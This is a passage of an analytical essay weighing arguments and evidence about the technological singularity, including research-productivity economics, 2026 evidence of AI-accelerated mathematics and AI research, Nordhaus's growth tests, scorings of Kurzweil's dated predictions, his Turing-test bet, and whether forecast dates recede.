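In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves explained why progress might slow down. They accepted that hardware would continue to improve, but argued that a machine with human abilities would need software that nobody could write without a deep scientific understanding of thought. They thought this understanding would come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The further scientists get into a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need, and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

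Kurzweil replied the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011). He repeated his argument from the small size of the genome and denied that software lags behind hardware. His example was a production-planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

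Kurzweil's example is striking, but he chose a favorable case. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson later surveyed 113 families of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) and found that about half had improved little or not at all.

Engineers went on to build capable AI without a theory of the brain, which did not fit either side's account very well. Allen and Greaves were right that understanding thought is slow work, since researchers still can't fully explain what happens inside a trained network. They were wrong that machines would have to wait for that understanding. Their argument about software no longer holds for the AI of 2026, though the complexity brake may still slow sciences where progress does require understanding.

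### More researchers for the same growth

The best evidence for a brake of some kind comes from economics. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), divided growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. In the United States that number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Productivity growth has not risen, so research productivity must have fallen, by an estimated factor of 41. On average it has halved about every thirteen years. The same pattern appears in crop yields, medicine and individual companies. The paper is also the source of the eighteenfold fall in research productivity for computer chips that Thorstad used against the intelligence explosion.

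These results bear on Kurzweil's model, in which knowledge (W) grows as dW/dt = W^p. Kurzweil assumed that p is 1. Bloom and his colleagues estimated how quickly research gets harder as knowledge accumulates. For a fixed number of researchers, their estimates imply a p of about 0.8 for computer chips and about −2.1 for the American economy as a whole.

| Value of p | Source | Knowledge after ten units of time, starting from 1 |
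|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kurzweil's assumption | 22,026 |
| 0.8 | Computer chips | 243 |
| −2.1 | The whole US economy | 3 |

So the steady exponential growth of the last century came from a research workforce that kept growing exponentially, rather than from existing knowledge speeding up new discoveries. A human workforce cannot grow exponentially forever.

Bloom and his colleagues counted percentage gains, which is the right unit here because the singularity depends on percentage growth. Researchers look less unproductive if one counts absolute amounts, since a gain of 2 per cent today adds much more output than a gain of 2 per cent did in 1930.

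Clark told his audience in Bangkok that AI was reversing the fall in research productivity. Early evidence from 2026 on whether he was right differs sharply between fields.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

Progress in mathematics has accelerated sharply. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four, so the annual rate is now about sixteen times that record.

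djbinder checked whether the AI results might be explained by counterexamples to statements that mathematicians had hoped to prove, which brute search can sometimes find. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human ones over the past decade, so AI relied on them slightly less than people had.

The amount of work is remarkable, and so is its low cost. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counted 63 per cent of the 372, or about 234, as fully solved. Each result took roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. Even if all 4,000 attempts cost $1,000 each, the total would be $4 million, enough to employ perhaps twenty or thirty mathematicians for a year. No group of that size has ever settled 234 open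 problems in a year. The total leaves out the far larger cost of developing the model, but the developer pays that once and can use the model for other work.

Research productivity in this field has stopped falling and jumped, which refutes any claim that ideas must always get harder to find. Yet mathematics is close to an ideal case for AI, because proofs need no experiments and a computer can check them. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for such checks. djbinder's count also has a ceiling, because only 68 problems are left on the list. At the recent pace they would last about thirteen months, after which the count could show no further acceleration even if research were still speeding up.

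New theorems are not yet new technology, either. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly, but the gain is so tiny that he didn't expect anyone to adopt it soon. He had no doubt that some of the ideas would have practical value once people understood them. Mathematics has usually become useful in this way, but it has often taken decades.

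In most sciences, researchers have to test ideas in the physical world, and AI has helped less with that step. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that they said AI saved them about seven hours a week, but nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. Hall describes the same contrast between desk work and laboratory work in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

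Saving seven hours in a forty-hour week would let someone do about 21 per cent more work if they used the time equally well, which is far short of a sixteenfold increase. The backlog suggests that even 21 per cent may be too high, because an untested hypothesis is not a discovery. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks therefore still holds for laboratory science, though it would weaken if robots began to run experiments as cheaply as models now write proofs.

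### AI research on AI

An intelligence explosion needs faster AI research but not, at least at first, faster chemistry. The best evidence on whether AI research is speeding up comes from a single company. Between August and October 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research. Its team examined data on released and unreleased models, staffing and computing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace.

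Faster growth in computing did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect this large by November, and the group brought its forecasts forward sharply.

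A doubling of progress implies a much bigger change in how fast the researchers work. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but did not take part in the study, worked through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. A model's abilities depend on the computing used to train it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that computing. If the growth in computing is unchanged, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
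2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed today is higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure. If she is right, ten times the work is producing twice the progress, so each unit of work yields a fifth of what it did. Bloom and his colleagues found the same pattern in the rest of the economy. The pattern in Cotra's figures comes partly from her assumptions, but it shows that a field can accelerate while its research productivity falls, provided the supply of researchers grows fast enough.

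The doubling itself should be treated with caution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tests involve tasks with clear answers. The main public measure also combines many tests into a single score and, as with chess ratings, a different scale could make the same progress look steeper or flatter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one sudden step and no change in the underlying rate, but the unreleased models make the acceleration clear to him.

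Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR is independent and has seen the data, so its word is much more credible than a company's own announcement, but readers outside the company can't check its reasoning and have to trust that the hidden evidence supports the conclusion.

In October, Google DeepMind found that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, which is evidence against acceleration. The finding appears in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model. Decrypt reported that the lab's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

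Kavukcuoglu's later remark about self-improvement included no measurement, and the head of a lab has a reason to make its methods sound advanced. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that AI agents already control part of the computing that goes into the next Gemini models. But the remark need not contradict the October report. If ideas in AI get harder to find, a lab needs more and more research work to keep its pace. AI could be supplying that extra work, which would make it a major cause of progress that isn't getting faster.

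One leading lab has probably sped up, while another had not by October. The difference may lie in how much each relies on AI, or only in how each measures progress. An outside study of Google DeepMind with the same access would help decide between the two. METR's result is evidence against the view that AI can't speed up its own development, but it doesn't yet establish the runaway process in Good's argument.

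### Economic growth

If technology were changing ever faster in ways that affected most people's lives, economic growth should eventually rise. Growth has accelerated over thousands of years. For most of history, output per person hardly changed from one century to the next. In the United States, however, it has grown by about 2 per cent a year on average since 1870. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without permanently raising the rate.

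In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked whether computers were about to change this. He defined an economic singularity as a point after which rapid improvement in computing makes growth accelerate sharply, and he looked for it in two places.

Nordhaus first looked for acceleration in what people buy. Suppose the computing sector grows by 50 per cent a year and makes up 5 per cent of the economy. It then adds 2.5 percentage points to growth. If computing becomes so cheap that its share falls to 1 per cent, it adds only half a point while still growing at 50 per cent. Growth then depends mostly on things that improve slowly, such as haircuts and nursing. Growth would accelerate only if people spent a rising share of their income on the sectors that improve fastest, and Nordhaus found that in general they did not.

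Nordhaus also looked at production. If computers can replace workers easily enough, companies can keep adding machines without running short of people, and output can grow as fast as the supply of machines. He listed seven signs that would show this happening, such as faster productivity growth. Five of them pointed away from a singularity. The two that pointed towards one were the rising share of income going to owners of capital and the rising share of information technology within capital. Even these trends would have taken about a century to reach the level he associated with a singularity.

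Nordhaus's data predate the present AI boom, so his forecast of a century is out of date. Past trends in how easily machines replace workers can't reflect a machine that does jobs earlier ones could not do at all. But his tests remain the right ones, because they measure the economy and not how impressive its inventions are. Even great advances in mathematics would not change the results until companies used them to produce something.

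The growth figures up to 2025 show no singularity. American output per hour grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973, about 1.5 per cent until 1995, about 3 per cent over the following decade and about 1.5 per cent until 2019. In 2024 and 2025 it grew by between 2 and 3 per cent a year. That is faster than in the 2010s, and AI may have contributed, but no faster than in the 1950s. The world economy grew by a little over 3 per cent in 2025, compared with more than 5 per cent a year in the 1960s.

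These figures are much stronger evidence about the present than about the next decade. Most of the mathematical results, and most of the acceleration that METR found, date from 2026, and new technologies have often taken a long time to affect output. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw the largest gains from electricity in the 1920s, after their owners had replaced the central steam engine with a motor for each machine and rearranged the buildings. Companies can adopt software faster than they can rebuild a factory, but they still have to work out how to use it, and the growing backlog of untested hypotheses in laboratories suggests that many haven't done so.

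## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have fared

Kurzweil's dated predictions test his forecasting more directly than broad trends in computing or economic growth do. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and readers can now compare his accounts of 2009 and 2019 with what happened. Estimates of his accuracy range from 7 to 94 per cent, mostly because the scorers used different rules.

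A careful scorer would decide before looking at the results what "common" means, how late an event can arrive and still count, and how much credit to give a half-right statement. The scorer should also have no stake in the outcome, and should give more credit for predictions that seemed unlikely at the time, because anyone can get a perfect score by predicting only what is already certain.

### Three predictions for 2009

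Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "the majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition", that this software is far more accurate than human transcriptionists, and that people still use keyboards. On a strict reading, the prediction is false, because people typed most text in 2009 and the software still made more mistakes than a careful human. A lenient scorer could split it into three claims and give Kurzweil a third of a point for the uncontroversial one, that people would still use keyboards.

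Kurzweil (2010) graded this prediction "partially correct" in his own review, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. His evidence was a dictation app that became popular on the iPhone in December 2009. By his account, its maker had grown out of the first major company he founded.

Kurzweil rated as fully correct his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" such as wristwatches, rings and earrings. His examples included music players clipped to blouses and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. But a phone in a pocket isn't embedded in the jacket, so a strict scorer would call the prediction false for 2009. Smartwatches have since made it true of wristwatches, but few people wear earrings that contain computers.

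Kurzweil also wrote that "computer displays built into eyeglasses are also used", with a tiny laser projecting the image onto the retina. He marked this correct because the US Army had such displays and two Japanese companies were making them, and he correctly pointed out that he had never said they would be common. But engineers had already built displays that project images onto the retina in the early 1990s, so on this reading the prediction was almost true when he made it. It was a real forecast only if he meant that many people would wear them, and few people did in 2009.

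### Kurzweil's marks for himself

Kurzweil has published two tallies of his predictions for 2009. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, gives the earlier one in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). In a January 2010 reply to a blogger, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", or 94 per cent together. When he later went through the book prediction by prediction, he counted 147 and judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, or 86 per cent together. He called another 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, so the number that fell short of essentially correct rose from 6 to 20.

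Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for predictions he expected to come true within a few years. He defended the category with a hypothetical computer that fails the Turing test in 2029 but passes it in 2033. He would lose a bet he had made on the date, but he argued that his vision of the future would still be right, because his critics had said such a machine was centuries away or impossible.

This is a fair reply to someone who says that a thing will never happen, but it is a poor way to judge dated predictions. Kurzweil explained that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. Rennie used this point against him, arguing that anyone who had started a business in 1999 that depended on self-driving cars or instant speech translation by 2009 could have been in trouble.

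When a quantity grows exponentially, a forecast can also look very wrong if judged by the size of the shortfall but nearly right if judged by the delay. Kurzweil predicted that the best supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second. In late 2010 the fastest machine performed about an eighth of that, and one critic called the prediction laughably wrong. IBM's Sequoia reached the figure in 2012, three years late. Either the shortfall or the delay could matter more to a company planning a product.

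Kurzweil is not the only futurist to have marked his own forecasts generously. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* describes another futurist's review of his own forecasts from the 1990s, in which he rated 66 per cent correct and 22 per cent essentially correct. The combined 88 per cent is almost the same as Kurzweil's total.

### Judges with less at stake

Stuart Armstrong, who studies predictions about AI, split the same chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark them from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide" (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). Nine people responded, one of whom marked every statement. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. Giving each volunteer equal weight, however many statements they had marked, hardly changed the result.

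A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was much harsher and found 30 per cent of the predictions true and 57 per cent false. Armstrong had been the most generous judge. He marked ten predictions picked at random and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. He concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

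In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, asking volunteers to judge them against the world as it was that year, before the pandemic. Thirty-four volunteers gave 3,078 ratings. More than half were "false", the lowest rating available, and only about a quarter were true or weakly true. The volunteers were unanimous on five statements, all of which they rated false. One would expect forecasts to be less accurate twenty years ahead than ten, but Kurzweil's theory is that technology follows predictable curves, so the drop in accuracy counts against it.

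The lowest figure comes from a software engineer who checked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7 per cent of them accurate. The engineer scored two other well-known futurists, Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon, at 3 and 10 per cent. By that standard Kurzweil was no worse than other futurists. People with detailed knowledge of a single industry did much better. One of them, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50 per cent.

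| Who scored | What they scored | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| The Youtopia group | The same chapter | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |
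| A software engineer | Wikipedia's list | 7% | – |

### Why the scores differ so much

Part of the difference comes from how scorers divide up the text. Suppose a forecaster writes paragraphs of three independent claims, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. A scorer who marks the claims individually will find 60 per cent of them correct. For the same forecasts, a scorer who accepts a paragraph only if all three claims are right will find 22 per cent of paragraphs correct (0.6³), and one who accepts a paragraph if any claim is right will find 94 per cent correct (1 − 0.4³).

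Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also reward padding. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, which made a failed prediction about road building half right, then wondered whether the second deserved any credit.

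Many of the predictions also depend on one another. If computers keep getting cheaper, a dozen predictions about small, portable and wireless computers may all come true together, and counting them separately would credit Kurzweil with twelve good guesses instead of one.

The remaining difference is mostly about the meaning of ordinary words. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct, partly because he counted each processing core in newer devices' chips as a computer. He also said that three-dimensional chips were in common use. IEEE Spectrum cited a forecast from a 2008 market survey that they would make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest of the chip market by 2015. The volunteers may have made the opposite mistake, marking true predictions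 false because they hadn't heard of a new product, and *Assessing Kurzweil* does not report any check on how much they knew.

The volunteers had no obvious stake and marked the text as it stood, so their scores are the best guide to how an ordinary reader would have understood the book. Those scores suggest that somewhat less than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were right. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was far better than chance, because a specific prediction can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. That is plausible, but nobody knows the chance rate. To measure Kurzweil's skill, someone would have had to ask other well-informed people in 1999 which of his statements they expected to come true.

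The hardest part of scoring a prediction afterwards is judging how surprising it was when it was made. Kurzweil's admirers often mention his 1990 prediction that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and information services. Rennie replied that the French could already see such a society. From 1981 the French government gave telephone subscribers free terminals for a service called Minitel, which they used to look up numbers, buy train tickets and exchange messages. By 1987 almost three million terminals were in use. Kurzweil correctly predicted that online services would become central to everyday life, at a time when many Americans had given up on the idea, but such services already existed.

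### What he got right and wrong

Kurzweil's predictions were most accurate where performance depended closely on computing power. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Chess programs had been improving fairly steadily as computers got faster, so a forecaster could estimate the date by extending the trend. Kurzweil's 1999 predictions that people would mainly use portable computers, and download music and books over wireless networks, also came true more or less on time.

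Several of his predictions about software came true late. A reader who reviewed the 2019 list in a 2020 comment on Armstrong's results noted that speech recognition, machine translation in ordinary conversation and glasses that display live captions had become practical only in the previous few years. In the late 1990s, when most AI researchers had turned to other methods, Kurzweil also predicted that massively parallel neural networks would be in wide use by 2019. He paired them with genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a kind of artificial breeding, but these never became nearly as important. Even so, as of 2026, the one about neural networks looks like one of the best predictions in the book.

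His predictions about materials and medicine did worse. He predicted that the circuits of 2019 would be three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes, but chip makers still use silicon. In 1999 he also had high hopes for angiogenesis inhibitors, drugs that starve tumours by cutting off their blood supply. In the main text of his book, he predicted only that they would help to reduce cancer. Elsewhere in the book, an imaginary interviewer from the future tells him that such drugs have ended most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he answers that this was not a prediction he had been willing to make. IEEE Spectrum called this having it both ways. Doctors do use these drugs, but cancer still kills millions of people every year. This is partly because drug development, like laboratory science, has bottlenecks that faster computers don't remove, such as the years of trials in people that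 a new drug has to go through.

Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality failed for another reason, which is that the price of computing can be used to predict what will be possible but not what people will choose. He expected people to spend much of their time in convincing virtual worlds by 2019, and the volunteers marked those predictions especially harshly. Good headsets exist and cost less than many phones, but most people don't want to wear one for hours. He also predicted that most meetings and teaching would take place remotely. The technology was ready years before 2019, but most people preferred to meet in person, so those predictions were false until the pandemic made them true for a while.

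Some failed predictions have come true in a different form. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but the intelligence is in the cars, not in the roads as Kurzweil expected. People routinely talk to computers in ordinary language, though usually without the animated face he imagined for 2009.

Armstrong suggested scoring the 2019 list again in 2029 and 2039. If Kurzweil is consistently ten years early, most of his predictions should be true by 2029. If he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, the progress he predicted for the twenty years from 1999 to 2019 should take forty, and most of the predictions should be true by 2039. But a rising score would only weakly support either idea. Most of the predictions describe inventions that people are unlikely to give up once they have them, so the total will tend to rise regardless.

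### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil's most important prediction still open is that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. They put up $20,000, which will go with interest to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

Alan Turing left many details of his test open, so the two men wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge spends two hours exchanging text messages with each foil and two hours with the computer, so a full trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The computer then has to pass in two ways:

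- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three foils.

The ranking condition makes the test harder than it looks, because even a perfect imitation could fail it by chance. If the computer were so convincing that the judges could only rank the candidates at random, it would meet the condition in 56 per cent of trials. Each session has at least three trials, but the published rules don't say how many the computer has to win. A perfect imitation would succeed about 18 per cent of the time if it had to win all three, and 59 per cent if it had to win two of three. The committee could therefore decide the bet when it sets the number of wins required.

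In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a teenage boy, made headlines for supposedly passing the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil was unimpressed, posted a transcript of his own conversation with it, and predicted a long period of dubious claims that machines had passed the test.

The evidence is much better now. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, reported experiments in which a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time and had to say which was the person. Judges who couldn't tell would choose each half the time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) gives the results from the published version of the study, which includes a later experiment with longer conversations.

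| Machine | Time | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing a character | 5 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, with no character | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5, playing a character | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing a character | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

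When GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who knew a lot about internet culture and used slang, judges chose it as the human significantly more often than they chose the real people. Other researchers found something similar in Finnish, which has far fewer speakers than English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes 36 games in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for the machine. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

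These results settle whether a machine can pass a short Turing test with ordinary judges. They also meet Turing's own standard better than many people realise. The popular rule that a machine passes if it fools 30 per cent of judges for five minutes comes from his prediction about the year 2000, which, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, he did not offer as the criterion. His criterion compared a judge's mistakes about a machine with those the judge would make in a game between a man and a woman.

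But these results don't settle the bet. Nearly a quarter of the five-minute judges thought that ELIZA, which mostly turns a person's statements back into questions, was more human than an actual human. The committee would presumably choose sharper judges and give them two hours. LLaMa did just as well in fifteen minutes as in five, so there is no sign yet that more time helps judges identify the machines. But two hours is eight times as long as fifteen minutes, and a judge could use it to check whether the candidate remembers what it said at the start or learns a new game at a human pace.

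Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, using the Kurzweil–Kapor rules. In October 2025 forecasters there put the chance at 85 per cent. That seems reasonable given how much the models have improved since GPT-4.5, although the luck involved in the ranking and the need to organise a proper session are reasons not to go much higher. The rules allow sessions before the final one in 2029, but whoever calls for one has to raise the money.

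If Kurzweil wins, he will have been right about a date that many experts thought absurd, but not necessarily about human-level intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026), Bergen said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", because the machines won by making the sort of mistakes people make. A model that answered every question quickly and correctly would be recognizable as a machine. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) finds no agreement even on whether language models have passed, and those who think they have still disagree about whether passing shows intelligence.

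A better test of the wider forecast is whether machines can do the full range of human intellectual work by the end of 2029. By late 2026 they were better than the best people at some of this work but still failed at other parts. A forecast of full human-level AI within three more years might still be wrong, but it no longer depends on trusting an extrapolated growth curve.

### Longevity escape velocity

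Kurzweil's other major open prediction concerns longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. If someone can expect to live another 20 years and medicine adds one month a year, they will have about 11 years left after a decade. If it adds a full year every year, they will still have 20.

Kurzweil accepts that people would still die of accidents, violence and infections, so they would not become immortal (Gefen, 2026, *By 2032, we will defeat aging*). If those causes killed one person in a thousand each year and ageing killed nobody, the average life would last about a thousand years.

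Kurzweil has more than once postponed the date by which he expects medicine to add more than a year to life expectancy every year. In his 2001 essay on accelerating returns, he wrote that this would happen "within ten years", or by 2011. In 2016 he predicted 2029, which was 18 years later than his first date and 13 years away instead of ten. Gefen reports that he now expects it in about 2032. Because the date has moved only about three years since 2016, it is now much closer, and another failure will be harder to excuse.

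The forecast for 2011 was far off. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year every year, but it was rising by about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the global gain came from poorer countries catching up. American life expectancy at birth was about 77 years in 2001 and 79 in 2024, a gain of roughly one month a year. That rate would have to increase about twelvefold to reach escape velocity.

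Even a jump of that size in one year wouldn't prove him right. American life expectancy rose by more than a year in 2022, but only because COVID-19 had killed so many people in 2021. Annual gains of about a year, sustained for several years among old people in an already healthy country, would be much better evidence. If Kurzweil means only that a few people with the best treatments will reach escape velocity, the national figures might not show it, and the prediction would have the same problem as his prediction about eyeglasses.

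Kurzweil now argues that AI is turning biology into an information technology. Computers can search millions of possible drugs, model how they act and pick out candidates for testing, whereas a laboratory could once try only a few. This is a better reason than he had in 2001, and AI may well speed up drug discovery. But most treatments aimed at ageing itself are still being tested in cells, animals or small early trials, according to Gefen, and many of those trials concern particular diseases of old age.

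Nobody has built a simulation of the human body good enough to replace a trial. Researchers can measure signs of ageing in the blood within months, but they don't know how reliably an improvement in those signs leads to a longer life. To find out, they have to see how long people live. A trial that enrolled healthy 65-year-olds in 2027 would have only five years of results by 2032, when most of the volunteers would be alive with or without the treatment.

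## Do the predicted dates keep receding?

Kurzweil has twice pushed back his date for longevity escape velocity, and critics say that the predicted dates for the singularity itself also keep receding. They say that forecasters, like failed prophets, always place the event soon enough to excite people but too far ahead for anyone to check the forecast during the forecaster's career, and then move the date when it arrives.

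In the early 1990s, Charles Platt complained to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, an early version of the charge that the dates keep receding. Vinge responded by giving a range of years, 2005 to 2030, to avoid "a relative-time ambiguity". His forecast can therefore be checked after 2030, whereas a prediction of "within thirty years" can be repeated indefinitely.

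### What would confirm the charge

The relevant measure is the number of years between when someone makes a forecast and the date they predict. A forecaster who says 2010 in 1990, 2020 in 2000 and 2030 in 2010 always puts the event twenty years away, which is the pattern the critics describe. A forecaster who says 2030 all three times does not fit that pattern, even if 2030 turns out to be wrong, and neither does one who revises the date to an earlier year.

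A predicted date can also slip for innocent reasons. Suppose that at the start of 2001 someone was sure that human-level AI would arrive within forty years, and thought every year equally likely. Their middle estimate would be the end of 2020. If no machine had appeared by then, their estimate would move to the end of 2030, and if none had appeared by that date either, to the end of 2035. The date would have moved twice, but the time left until it would have shrunk from twenty years to ten and then to five.

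A forecaster can honestly keep predicting that a breakthrough is the same number of years away. Someone who thinks the chance of a breakthrough is 3.4 per cent every year will give even odds of one within twenty years, and will give the same answer after ten years without one. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, allows for this possibility. But this forecaster has learned nothing from ten years of research about how much work remains, so a constant distance is a bad sign even when the forecasts are made honestly.

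People who have learned only that the predicted machine has not arrived yet have no reason to move their date earlier. If they do, they have either found other evidence or been influenced by the mood of people around them.

### Four forecasters

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Predicted date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | by 2000 | 35 |
| Moravec | 1976 | Machines that think as well as people | about 1986 | 10 |
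| Moravec | 1988 | Supercomputer as powerful as a brain | 2010 | 22 |
| Moravec | 1999 | Robots that reason as well as people | 2040 | 41 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | 30 |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | Human-level AI | 2029 | 5 |

Only Moravec's predicted dates have receded, and the change from 2010 to 2040 is smaller than it looks because the earlier date was for hardware. In the same book, *Mind Children*, he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038, so his date for the robots hardly changed. The larger delay came before that book, after his 1976 paper had given a forecast of ten years.

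Good's prediction was wrong, but one missed date doesn't show that predicted dates keep receding. Vinge kept the same range of dates until he died. Kurzweil's record is the clearest counterexample, since the time left until his predicted date has fallen from thirty years to three. His consistency is slightly suspicious, though, because he kept that date after two of his expectations proved wrong. After 2005 the price of computing fell more slowly than he had forecast, and engineers built capable AI without the brain scans he had expected them to need.

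### Ninety-five predictions

Four famous forecasters are too few to represent the field. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had assembled for the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI. Of these, 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year. Vinge's window, for example, becomes 2017, which was 24 years away when he wrote.

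The predictions varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Many nevertheless clustered between 16 and 25 years ahead, the range given for AI in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert (34 per cent) and 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). The experts' predictions looked almost the same as everyone else's and as 15 older predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting dates.

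They had expected something like this. Experts develop good judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody had received such feedback on predictions of human-level AI. The paper also distinguished insight, which can't be scheduled, from the routine work it called grind, which project managers can plan. Its example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for so long that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved". Fourteen years later, in November 2026, Alpöge proved it with the help of Anthropic's AI.

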